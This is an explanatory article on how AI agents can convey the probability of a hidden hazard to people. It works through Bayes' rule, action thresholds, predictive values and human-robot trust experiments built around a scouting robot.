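# How agents tell people the probability of a hidden hazard

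## Hidden hazards, machine beliefs and the point at which to act

A hidden hazard is a danger that may or may not be present and that a person cannot observe before acting. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* builds its analysis of warning systems around the example of ice in an aircraft's carburettor, which can make the engine fail and which the pilot learns of from a sensor. Gas behind a factory door and a computer command that would erase files still in use are also hidden hazards. In such cases a machine often has evidence that the person lacks, though the evidence is seldom conclusive. AI researchers call a machine that gathers evidence and acts on it an agent, and they call the probability it assigns to each possible state of the world its belief. The person must decide whether to take a precaution, and the agent can inform that decision only through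 a message.

*Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of a simulated military exercise in which a person and a robot search 15 buildings in a town. The robot surveys each building first, using a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera for spotting gunmen and a microphone for picking up suspicious talk, and declares the building safe or dangerous. The person then enters with or without protective gear, which takes 20 seconds to put on and 20 seconds to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear injures the person and delays the team by three minutes. The mission fails unless the person enters all 15 buildings within ten minutes.

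Wearing the gear at every door would take 15 × 40 = 600 seconds, the entire ten minutes, and never wearing it risks injuries, four of which would take twelve minutes. The partner therefore has a reason to listen to the robot, but also a reason to doubt it, because the experimenters made its observations only 80% accurate and it misjudges three buildings in every town. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, used an earlier version with eight buildings and slower gear, which took 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. An injury in that version was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

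### How the agent arrives at a probability

The robot's reasoning follows a model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the true state of the world, only readings whose probabilities depend on that state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. "Decision process" means that the agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) apply this model to the scouting robot in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*. The hidden state includes whether there are gunmen or chemicals in the building. The readings come from sensors that usually detect a threat but sometimes miss one, and can also report one that isn't there. The rewards favour a finished search and a healthy teammate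 and count against lost time.

Such a robot cannot always pick the most likely state and act as if it were true. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains that an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account, because a lost robot should look for a landmark before it moves on. The agent therefore keeps a probability for every possible state. When a new reading comes in, it works out how probable each state was just before the reading, multiplies that by the chance of getting this reading in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the agent calculates this correctly, it doesn't need to store anything else about the past, because its current belief already contains everything its earlier readings could contribute.

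Scanning a building does not change what is inside, and with only two states, hazard or no hazard, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule:

P(hazard | warning) = h × b / [h × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of buildings that are dangerous. The hit rate *h* is the share of dangerous buildings in which the sensor gives a warning, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of safe buildings in which it gives one. With a base rate of 20%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% (round numbers for illustration, not the experimenters' settings), the belief after a warning is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the sensor gives no warning, 1 − *h* and 1 − *f* replace *h* and *f*, and the belief falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%.

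Many people find 69% surprisingly low for a sensor that is right nine times in ten. The reason is easier to see in a count of 100 buildings, 20 of them dangerous:

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 hits | 8 false alarms | 26 |
| Silence | 2 misses | 72 correct rejections | 74 |

Safe buildings outnumber dangerous ones four to one, so even a small rate of false alarms among them adds up, and only 18 of the 26 warnings are real. The four names in the table come from signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and instruments pick out a signal from noise. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) sets out the same four outcomes and the rates computed from them. The theory also distinguishes a detector's sensitivity, which is its ability to tell signal from noise, from the cutoff above which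 it reports a signal (Douer and Meyer, 2019, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*). A plain accuracy figure combines the two. Designers can move the cutoff without improving the sensor. If the readings for signal and noise follow bell curves of equal width, as the simplest version of the theory assumes, a lower cutoff could let the sensor in the example catch 95% of hazards instead of 90%, but it would then raise a false alarm in about 18% of safe buildings.

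Each further reading updates the belief left by the previous one in the same way. A second warning from an equally good sensor would raise the robot's belief from 69% to 95%. If the second sensor gives no warning, the belief drops back to exactly 20%, because the two readings cancel. Both figures assume that the sensors err independently. If the same smoke blinds both, the second reading changes the belief much less than calculated.

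### Whether the probability deserves to be believed

A belief of 69% is accurate if, among all the buildings to which the robot assigns 69%, about 69% should turn out to be dangerous. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and Bayes' rule does not guarantee it. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the agent's belief gives the true probabilities because the agent computes it from a correct model of the world and of its own sensors. A real robot may not have such a model. Suppose that the camera has degraded and now catches only half of the dangerous buildings, but the detection rate in the robot's model is still 90%. After silence, the robot will apply Bayes' rule correctly and still report 2.7%, when the true figure is about 12%. Wang and colleagues point out that an experimenter can produce this fault on purpose by letting the robot over- or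 underestimate the accuracy of its sensors.

Calibration alone does not make an agent useful. If 20% of the buildings in a town are dangerous, a robot that ignored its sensors and announced 20% at every door would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would not help its partner decide which buildings to enter. A useful agent must also give dangerous buildings higher probabilities than safe ones, with a large enough difference to affect what its partner does.

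### The action threshold

How widely is enough depends on what the precaution costs. Let *p* be the probability that a building is dangerous. Under the 2018 rules, going in with gear costs 40 seconds whatever is inside. Going in without it costs nothing if the building is safe and 180 seconds if it is not, which comes to 180 × *p* on average. Gear is the cheaper choice when

40 < 180 × *p*, that is, when *p* > 40/180, or about 22%.

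This is the action threshold: the probability of hazard above which taking the precaution costs less on average than going without it.

| Probability of hazard | Average loss with gear | Average loss without gear | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (after silence) | 40 s | 5 s | No gear |
| 10% | 40 s | 18 s | No gear |
| 20% (base rate) | 40 s | 36 s | No gear |
| 33% | 40 s | 59 s | Gear |
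| 69% (after a warning) | 40 s | 125 s | Gear |

The threshold for putting on protective gear is far below one half. If a building has a 33% chance of being dangerous, it is twice as likely to be safe as not, but wearing the gear is still the better choice. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences for their robot that include "I think the doctor's office is safe" and a follow-up giving 67% confidence in that assessment. Under the 2018 values for injury and delay, a teammate who hears both should put the gear on. This need not contradict the robot, because "safe" can mean either "more likely safe than not" or "safe enough to enter unprotected". The robot chooses its verdict by combining its belief with its rewards, so the verdict also depends on how much an injury matters compared with delay. If the designers give the teammate's health less weight, the same belief can lead the robot to say "safe".

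Some mistakes therefore also waste more time than others. Wearing gear when the probability of a hazard is 20% wastes four seconds on average, while leaving it off at 69% wastes 85. A message that blurs the difference between 20% and 25% does little harm, but one that makes 69% sound like 15% does a lot.

Without the robot, a partner who knows only the base rate should never wear gear and will lose an average of 36 seconds per building. A partner who wears gear only after a warning loses an average of 14 seconds: 40 seconds in the 26% of buildings where the robot gives a warning, plus 180 seconds in the 2% where it misses a hazard. Over 15 buildings, the robot's warnings reduce the expected loss from 540 seconds to 210.

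Signal detection theory gives the same result. Douer and Meyer give the best cutoff for a person working alone as the odds against a signal, multiplied by the loss from a needless response and divided by the benefit of a justified one. In the scouting task, the odds against danger are 4 to 1, putting on needless gear takes 40 seconds, and justified gear saves 180 − 40 = 140 seconds. The cutoff is therefore 4 × 40/140, or 1.14, so it is worth putting on the gear whenever a reading is at least 1.14 times as likely to come from a dangerous building as from a safe one. The cutoff is close to one because the base rate of 20% is already just under the threshold for acting, and very little evidence is needed to raise the belief above it.

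Sometimes the best choice is to look again before deciding. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds, a lower one between withholding treatment and testing, and a higher one between testing and treating at once. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the same structure with an agent facing two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door to the reward earns 10 points, opening the door to the tiger loses 100, and listening loses 1. With a single move left, opening a door that hides the tiger with probability *b* earns 10 − 110*b* points on average. This is better than listening only if *b* is below 10%, so the agent should listen unless it is more than 90% sure which door hides the tiger.

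For the scouting robot, another scan is useful only if its result could move the belief across the threshold for acting, so the scan's value depends on the current belief. The first scan lowers the average loss from 36 seconds to 14, so it is worth spending up to 22 seconds on. If it gives no warning, a second scan has no value, because even a warning would only bring the belief back up to 20%, and the partner would still go in without gear. If the first scan gives a warning, a second could change the decision, but it would save less than two seconds on average.

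### What the threshold assumes

The 22% threshold assumes, for simplicity, that the gear protects completely and that only time matters. If the gear prevents only 80% of injuries, it saves 0.8 × 180 = 144 seconds in a dangerous building instead of 180, and the threshold rises to 40/144, or 28%.

The second matters much more. Three minutes is the penalty for an injury in a game. Somebody who would accept an hour's delay to avoid being hurt has a threshold of 40/3,600, or about 1%. The example robot is useless to that person, who would wear the gear at every door because the chance of danger is still 2.7% when the robot is silent. Only a better sensor or quicker gear would change this, not a reworded message.

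The ten-minute limit also complicates the calculation, because a team with a deadline should care about finishing on time rather than about average delay. If two buildings remain and 100 seconds are left, ignoring walking and searching time, an injury in the first building would end the mission but putting on gear would not, so gear makes sense even at a 5% probability of danger. With 30 seconds left, putting on gear at the first door would use up the remaining time, so the team can finish only by going in unprotected, whatever the robot reports. In the earlier version of the task, the threshold for wearing gear falls as the mission goes on, because a fatal injury loses roughly the time already spent. Considering time alone, gear that takes a minute to put on is worth wearing above 33% when the team is three minutes in, and above 10% when it is ten minutes in.

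The threshold for acting thus depends on the person and the moment, so an agent that knows the probability well may still know little about the threshold.

### What people do with the message, and what they feel about it

Meyer divided the partner's response into two kinds of behaviour. Compliance is acting on the agent's warnings, as when the robot reports danger and the partner reaches for the gear. Reliance is taking no precaution and making no check when the agent gives no warning. The distinction matters because each can go wrong separately. At the extremes, *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) describes a person who accepts every alarm without confirming it as over-complying, and one who stops monitoring because no alarm has sounded as over-relying. Over-compliance wastes time on false alarms, and over-reliance leads to injury when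 the agent misses something.

The scouting studies use "compliance" more broadly than Meyer does. Wang and colleagues count every decision that matches the robot's recommendation, so their measure of compliance includes a partner who walks in unprotected after hearing "safe", which Meyer calls reliance. Readers cannot tell from this single percentage whether a partner ignores warnings or distrusts all-clears.

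*Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will further their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. It places trust in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust, which is an attitude, therefore doesn't always lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own ability to do the job also affect reliance. The scouting studies accordingly measure trust and reliance separately, with a questionnaire on the robot's ability after each mission and a log of what the partner did at each door.

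Drnec and colleagues conclude from the literature that levels of trust do not map uniquely onto behaviour. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, still report that in driving research trust informs reliance but the two may not match. The action threshold is a further, non-psychological reason for the mismatch. If a partner distrusts the robot and takes its warning to mean a 30% chance of danger instead of 69%, the gear is still worth wearing, so the partner behaves just as someone who believed the robot would. If the gear took 150 seconds instead of 40, the threshold would rise to 83%, and a partner who fully trusted the robot's 69% would be right to ignore the warning. An observer who inferred trust from behaviour would wrongly conclude that the first partner trusted the robot and the second did not.

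Lee and See use "calibration" differently, to mean how closely a person's trust matches the automation's actual capabilities. A person may trust a robot far too little even when its probabilities exactly match how often hazards occur, and improving the robot's calculations will not correct this.

A good message, then, has to leave the person on the right side of the threshold, and for the right reason. Meeting the first condition saves time and prevents injuries. A message can fail it by conveying the wrong probability, or by conveying the right one to someone who compares it with the wrong threshold, such as one half. The second condition is easy to overlook because, as long as red means 69% and gear takes 40 seconds, a partner who puts on gear at every red light makes the same choices as one who understands the odds. If the team moves to a town where only one building in fifty is dangerous,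 the same red light from the same sensor means about 16%. The partner who understands the odds will then take the gear off, if the message gave them a way to notice the difference.

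## Choosing which probability to state

The scouting robot's designers can express its single belief about the doctor's office in several true sentences, and Wang and colleagues wrote templates for them. One template reports that the office is "safe" with 67% confidence. Another uses the outcomes the robot predicts for each action, and says of entering the office without protective gear, "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured." If everyone who enters a dangerous building without gear gets hurt, the two messages carry the same information, because the probability of injury equals the probability that the office is dangerous.

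The two wordings can still lead people to act differently. A partner who hears a 33% chance of injury can compare it directly with the 22% threshold and put the gear on. If the partner hears "safe" and 67% instead, they have to disregard the verdict and subtract 67% from 100% before making that comparison. Anyone who stops at "safe, and probably right" goes in unprotected. The injury wording can also fail, since some people will treat any probability below one half as unlikely, but it names the event that the gear prevents.

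In their 2016 experiment, Wang and colleagues gave participants the confidence wording, the robot's sensor readings or the bare verdict, but never the injury wording, so nobody knows how many would have done better with it. Some people may do the subtraction without being prompted. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) asked 750 people to decide, with the help of an AI recommendation, which job candidates to interview. Some saw a candidate's probability of success and others the equivalent probability of failure, and the wording made no significant difference to their decisions. But in earlier work that Sánchez Olszewski cites, job seekers were more willing to accept an offer after reading that 85% of employees were satisfied than after reading that 15% were dissatisfied. Neither task had an obvious threshold like the 22% in the scouting game, so neither result shows how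 often the confidence wording would lead a partner to enter a building unprotected.

### Confidence in a verdict

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) explains that "80% confidence" in AI research usually means a probability of 0.8 that the machine's prediction is correct. If a robot always announces the more likely state, its confidence is high when the probability of danger is near 0 or 1, and lowest when that probability is 0.5.

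| Probability of hazard | Verdict | Confidence in the verdict | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Safe | 97% | No gear |
| 22% | Safe | 78% | About equal |
| 33% | Safe | 67% | Gear |
| 78% | Dangerous | 78% | Gear |
| 95% | Dangerous | 95% | Gear |

In one of Wang and colleagues' sample messages, the robot declares a café dangerous with 78% confidence. If it instead said "safe" with 78% confidence, the partner would be almost exactly at the threshold for wearing the gear. A partner could act correctly on such messages by wearing the gear whenever the robot says "dangerous" and whenever it says "safe" with less than 78% confidence. Few people would work out that rule while standing at a door. They would also have to remember that lower confidence means more danger after "safe" but less after "dangerous".

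*As Confidence Aligns* also describes an ideal division of labour, in which the final decision follows whichever is more confident, the human or the AI. This rule favours the answer more likely to be correct, but acting on that answer may not minimise expected loss. Suppose the partner is 60% sure that the office is dangerous and the robot is 67% sure that it is safe. Under the rule, the partner goes in without gear, even though both estimates of the danger, 60% and 33%, are well above the threshold.

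Calibrated confidence may not be enough for a partner who has their own evidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of payoffs, there are situations in which a rational person can never decide optimally from calibrated confidence in the predicted answer. Optimal decisions become possible if the machine's confidence is suitably related to the person's confidence in their own prediction. Stating the probability of a hazard instead does not solve the problem, because when there are only two possible states, the verdict and its confidence already determine that probability.

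### Four kinds of figure

Designers can also describe the detector's general record instead of the building in question. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) sorts such figures into three kinds. The first is overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. The second consists of the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that turn out to be real hazards, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of silences in which there is no hazard. The third consists of the hit rate, which is the share of hazards that trigger a warning, and the correct-rejection rate, which is the share of harmless cases that pass in silence. Any of these figures can differ from the probability of a hazard now, which takes into account everything the agent has observed about the present case.

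For the example robot of the previous section, and for an airport luggage scanner that Du and colleagues use as an illustration, the figures are:

| Figure | Scouting robot | Luggage scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of hazards | 20% | 1% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 95% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 90% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |
| Negative predictive value | 97% | 99.9% |

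If 1% of 10,000 bags contain a threat, the alarm sounds for 95 of those 100 bags. It also sounds for 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which makes 495 false alarms. So 95 of the 590 alarms are real, which gives the scanner's 16%. The hit rate divides the 95 bags by the 100 threats, while the positive predictive value divides them by the 590 alarms. An officer who hears an alarm knows that the bag is among the 590 but not whether it is among the 100, so only the positive predictive value describes the officer's situation.

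People often confuse the probability that a test will detect a hazard with the probability that the hazard is present after a positive test. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard medical example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. When asked for this probability, both physicians and patients have answered with the 80% detection rate, or with that rate minus the 10% false-positive rate.

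Overall accuracy has a different defect, in that it can be high for a scanner that misses every hazard. A scanner that never sounded an alarm would classify 99% of the bags correctly, four percentage points more than the one in the example.

Du and colleagues remark that, leaving aside the harm from a missed threat, the officer would need to search only 16 bags in every 100 alarms. But the officer can't tell which 16. Since a missed bomb does vastly more harm than a search, 16% is far above any sensible threshold for searching, and the officer should still open every bag that sets off the alarm. The correct figure changes what the officer expects to find, and perhaps how they conduct the search, because the bag's owner is probably innocent.

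Predictive values change with the base rate, as when the scouting team moved to a safer town, while hit rates stay largely the same. Von Felten and colleagues describe a disease-screening tool whose developers trained it on data from a dengue outbreak. When dengue is rare again, the tool may diagnose it too often and overlook more common illnesses. An engineer choosing between sensors therefore needs hit and correct-rejection rates, which can be used in different towns, while the person at the door needs a predictive value, which combines those rates with the local base rate.

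A predictive value is also an average over all the times the agent sent the same message. Suppose that 18 of the robot's 26 warnings come from strong readings, and 17 of those warnings are correct. The other eight come from faint readings, and one is correct. In total, 18 of the 26 warnings are correct, so the positive predictive value is still 69%. But the probability of danger is 94% after a strong reading and about 12% after a faint one, which is too low to make the gear worth wearing. An agent that can tell the readings apart should state the probability for the current reading. A simple alarm gives the same signal for both, so it can offer only its predictive values.

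### What happened when operators saw different figures

Du and colleagues compared the three kinds of figure in an experiment with 60 university students. Each student steered a simulated swarm of drones by using a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair, and also had to report any person who appeared in four photographs from the drones. The two tasks were on separate displays. Students could see only one at a time, and switching took half a second. An automatic detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a threat and was otherwise silent. Students could rely on the detector or switch displays to check. In each ten-second trial, they could earn up to 10 points for tracking and up to 5 for detection, with fewer points for a slow report.

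Every student learned about only one kind of figure and practised calculating it from an example until they got it right. The figure then stayed on the screen. Each student completed 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one. A report after an alert counted as compliance only if the student had not checked the photographs first.

| | Overall accuracy | Predictive values | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
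|---|---|---|---|
| *Weaker detector: figures shown* | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Reliance | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Compliance | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Trust (0–100) | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| Total score (0–15) | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
| *Stronger detector: figures shown* | 90% | 78% and 97% | 93% and 89% |
| Reliance | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Compliance | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Trust (0–100) | 77 | 72 | 70 |
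| Total score (0–15) | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |

Students who saw predictive values relied on the detector's silence most, and the gap was widest with the weaker detector. Those who saw hit and correct-rejection rates had the lowest total scores. Students who saw predictive values did not score significantly higher than those who saw overall accuracy. Neither trust nor compliance differed significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in what students did when the detector was silent.

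The extra points came from steering. Detection accuracy was nearly the same in all three groups, between 84% and 86% with the weaker detector and between 90% and 91% with the stronger one. Students who distrusted the detector's silence kept switching to the photographs, and they lost sight of the drifting circle each time. Many also checked the photographs after alerts, and some told the experimenters this was partly because tracking was boring. Checking let them catch the detector's mistakes, which helps explain why detection accuracy hardly differed between the groups.

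Du and colleagues reason that the operator needs to check only the 8 or 3 silences in 100 that hide a threat, so they treat 92% and 97% as the ideal rates of reliance. This has the same flaw as the advice about luggage, because the operator cannot tell which silences those are. With the weaker detector, checking after a silence could recover at most 5 points in 8% of cases, or 0.4 points on average. In a pilot study, participants scored 3.7 fewer tracking points per trial when they did both tasks at once. The best policy was therefore probably never to check after a silence. The group with predictive values still came closest to the ideal when it is set at 100% instead of 92%.

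If students misread the displayed figure as the chance that a silence was correct, that would explain much of the pattern. With the weaker detector, they would have read this chance as 92%, 74% or 69%, depending on the group, and reliance was 84%, 47% and 38% respectively. The order is the same with the stronger detector. Students shown hit and correct-rejection rates would then have thought a silent scene had a 69% chance of being clear, when the true figure was 92%.

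The students could not easily have corrected the mistake. Working out a predictive value from hit and correct-rejection rates requires the base rate, and the experimenters did not tell anyone that a threat appeared in 30% of trials. The students could only estimate it as they went along. To a large extent, then, the experiment compared a complete message with an incomplete one. It also used a detector set to produce more false alarms than misses, and a base rate far above that of most real emergencies. Du and colleagues expect predictive values to help more when hazards are rare, which is plausible given the luggage example, but their experiment did not test it.

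Stating the two predictive values separately may also keep people's experience of the warnings from affecting what they do in silence. In an experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, compliance did not depend on the negative predictive value, but reliance depended on both values. In Du and colleagues' study, the students who knew that only 54% of the weaker detector's alerts were real also knew that 92% of its silences were correct, and they seldom checked after silence.

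### A probability of what, where and when

People can be misled by a correct probability if they misunderstand which event it refers to. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Respondents could choose between rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of people in each European city did. Europeans most often chose rain for 30% of the time. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, a woman in Berlin said that 30 out of 100 clouds would be black, and a few people said that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

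Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of cases that the percentage refers to. Someone told "30%" may not know whether it means 30% of days, hours, districts or experts. They describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

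The confusion may be smaller than the European answers suggest. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss a 1980 survey of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, in which only 3% chose the "time" reading and 3% the "area" reading. But that survey described the correct kind of answer in more detail, and most of its respondents were students. The psychologist Susan Joslyn, quoted in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), reports that many people take a 20% chance of rain to mean rain over a fifth of the area or for a fifth of the period.

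The misreading didn't change behaviour much either. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people at what probability of rain they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. Those who chose "days" answered 56% on average, those who chose "time" 54%, and those who chose "region" 51%. But an umbrella works equally well whichever reading is right. If a partner hears "a 30% chance of gas in the warehouse" and thinks it means gas in 30% of the rooms, they may assume the entrance hall is safe. If they think it means gas 30% of the time, they may decide to wait outside for a while. Neither plan reduces the risk of entering if the gas is either everywhere or nowhere and does not disperse.

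The time span a probability covers can by itself reverse a decision. After a silent scan, the example robot's probability of danger is 2.7%, too low to justify wearing the gear. If the scans of all 15 buildings are silent and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one building is dangerous is 34%. Both figures are correct, but a partner who compares the 34% with the threshold at each door will wear the gear 15 times and use up the whole ten minutes to avoid an average loss of about 73 seconds.

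It also matters whether the percentage is the probability of the hazard or of the harm. Suppose gunmen notice only half of the people who walk in on them. A 33% probability of gunmen is then a 16.5% probability of injury without gear. A partner who goes in without gear loses 30 seconds on average, less than the 40 seconds it takes to put the gear on and take it off. A partner who compared 33% with the 22% threshold would therefore wear the gear needlessly. For the probability of injury without gear, the threshold stays at 22% however often the hazard does harm, because the partner loses 180 seconds per injury. This is a reason to state the probability of injury without gear whenever the agent can estimate it.

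### "There is a probability" and "I am certain"

Wang and colleagues note that probability and confidence are generally different concepts, and that they used one to approximate the other. In five studies, Løhre and Teigen (2016) found that people also distinguish statements such as "there is a 60% probability" from "I am 60% certain". Participants judged the impersonal form to be more objective and reliable, and thought the personal form revealed more of the speaker's own view. In conversations about football, they expected a speaker's stated certainty to be about 10% higher than the corresponding probability. An agent that switches from one form to the other may therefore change its message even if it keeps the same number.

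Fox and Ülkümen (2017) point out in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)* that those sentences differ both in whether they mention the speaker ("I am" or "there is") and in the term they use ("certain" or "probability"). To separate the two effects, they asked 192 people to rate eight sentences that all gave an 80% forecast of rain. Impersonal sentences seemed more objective than "I" sentences by about one point on a four-point scale, while the choice of term had no significant effect on apparent objectivity. Terms such as "probability" and "chance" did make people think slightly more about how often such signs had led to rain in the past, by 0.13 of a point. This effect is so small that a designer who wants people to think of similar cases would do better to mention them outright.

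Løhre also found in later experiments that people judged leaders moderately more competent when they used the impersonal "It is uncertain" than when they said "I am uncertain". These are impressions of human speakers, and none of the studies measured whether anyone took a precaution. Still, a robot should not gain credibility by sounding objective when nobody has checked its sensor model against real buildings. "I estimate a 33% probability" still refers to the event's probability and makes clear that the estimate is the robot's own.

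### A template for a complete statement

Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding a sentence to rain forecasts to explain what the percentage refers to and rule out wrong interpretations. An agent can do the same for a hidden hazard by stating each detail that a listener might otherwise assume wrongly.

| Part | Scouting example | Misreading it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | "I estimate a 33% probability" | Confidence in a verdict |
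| Event | "that you will be injured" | Presence of a hazard that may do no harm |
| Place | "in the doctor's office" | A share of the town or of the rooms |
| Time span | "during this search" | The risk over the whole mission |
| Condition | "if you go in without gear" | The risk with the gear on |
| Reference class | "as in about 33 of 100 buildings with readings like these" | A share of the time or of the sensors |

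A coding assistant can fill in the same blanks: "I estimate a 5% probability that running this command now, without a backup, will erase files you still need in this folder, as in about 5 of 100 similar cases." An alarm that can only sound or stay silent cannot give such a statement, but its makers can print its positive and negative predictive values beside it, along with the base rate at which they hold.

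## Giving a verdict, a number or both

An agent that can estimate the probability of a hazard can report a verdict such as "safe", the probability itself, a recommended action such as "wear the gear", or some combination of these. Someone who hears a probability still has to compare it with the action threshold, whereas a recommendation already includes that comparison, made by the agent using costs that its designers chose. Someone who hears only a verdict cannot tell whether it takes costs into account.

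### A robot with a faulty camera

In 2016 Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of message on 160 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed complete data from 140 of them. Each person worked with one robot through three missions of eight buildings. Some people heard only the robot's verdict, others also heard its confidence in the verdict, and the rest heard the verdict and what each sensor had detected. The robot either was faultless or had a bad camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it called some dangerous buildings safe. About one verdict in six was wrong.

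For the people who had the faulty robot, the results were:

| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence | Verdict and sensor observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 19 | 18 |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Mission success | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Agreement with the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |

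Adding either the confidence figure or the sensor observations to the verdict significantly improved every measure except agreement, and the two did about equally well. Following the robot at every door would have been right roughly 83% of the time. People who heard only the verdict did worse than that, so many of them must have overruled the robot when it was right. People who also heard the confidence figure did better than 83%.

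With the faultless robot, the message had no significant effect on any outcome measured. People made the correct decision 93.4% of the time with the verdict alone and 87.8% with the confidence figure. The groups had only 21 to 30 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If the drop is real, a likely cause is that some people overruled correct verdicts because the stated confidence was low.

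The percentage of correct decisions is a crude measure for this task because it gives a wasted minute the same weight as a fatal injury. The researchers must have counted unnecessary gear as a mistake, since the percentage exactly equals the rate of agreement with the faultless robot. Mission success is closer to what a team would care about, and it showed a larger gain.

When the robots gave a confidence figure, people trusted the faulty one (6.15) almost as much as the faultless one (6.18). That looks like poor calibration in Lee and See's sense, because only one of them made mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty robot may have earned this trust because the additional information made it more useful. Both readings fit the data, since a person can trust a robot to help without trusting every verdict.

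### Eight robots in eight towns

In a 2018 experiment by Wang and colleagues, 61 students at an American military school each completed eight missions, each with a different robot. The robots differed in whether they stated their confidence, whether they looked like a dog or a wheeled machine, and whether they admitted each mistake and promised to learn from it. Every robot misjudged three of the 15 buildings in a town.

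| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty component (0–1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

Students followed the robot less but trusted it more when it gave a confidence figure. When it gave no figure, they followed it into buildings it had misjudged, and Wang and colleagues suppose that they thought less of it afterwards. An experimenter who took agreement as a sign of trust would have wrongly concluded that the students preferred the robot that gave no figure.

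Wang and colleagues point out that 78.9% agreement is close to the robot's 80% accuracy. The match alone is weak evidence, because a student who overruled any three verdicts in a town would also agree 80% of the time. The rise in correct decisions is better evidence, because it means the students' disagreements were more often with verdicts the robot got wrong.

After the first mission, before any student had met a second robot, students already trusted the silent robots less than the more forthcoming ones (2.91 against 5.00). The low ratings therefore can't have come only from comparing the two kinds.

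Students felt they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence, but they were worse at naming the part that needed repair. A confidence figure gives no information about parts such as the camera. Wang and colleagues think students who had the figure let it guide them, while the others had to work out for themselves what was wrong. For a team that must also repair its robot, sensor observations have the advantage of giving information about its parts.

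After the first mission, students trusted the dog-like robot less than the wheeled one (3.58 against 4.39), the opposite of what the researchers had expected, but the difference was not significant from the second mission on. The promise to learn had no significant overall effect, perhaps because students never worked with the same robot again and could not see whether it improved. All the participants were students aged 18 to 23 exploring virtual buildings. The robot's accuracy was always 80%, so the experiment cannot show how the benefit of a confidence figure changes when errors are rarer.

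### Why the number helped

In both experiments the robot was less confident when it was wrong. If the camera missed a gunman, the microphone could still pick up a hostile conversation. The robot combined the two readings, so it might still say "safe", but with lower confidence. Wang and colleagues note that a partner could therefore learn a simple rule, such as not following any verdict with less than 75% confidence.

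For "safe" verdicts, that rule is close to the 78% cutoff that follows from the 2018 costs, so it is nearly right even if the robot has no fault. The number can therefore help a partner spot verdicts that are probably wrong, as well as verdicts that are probably right but still too risky to act on.

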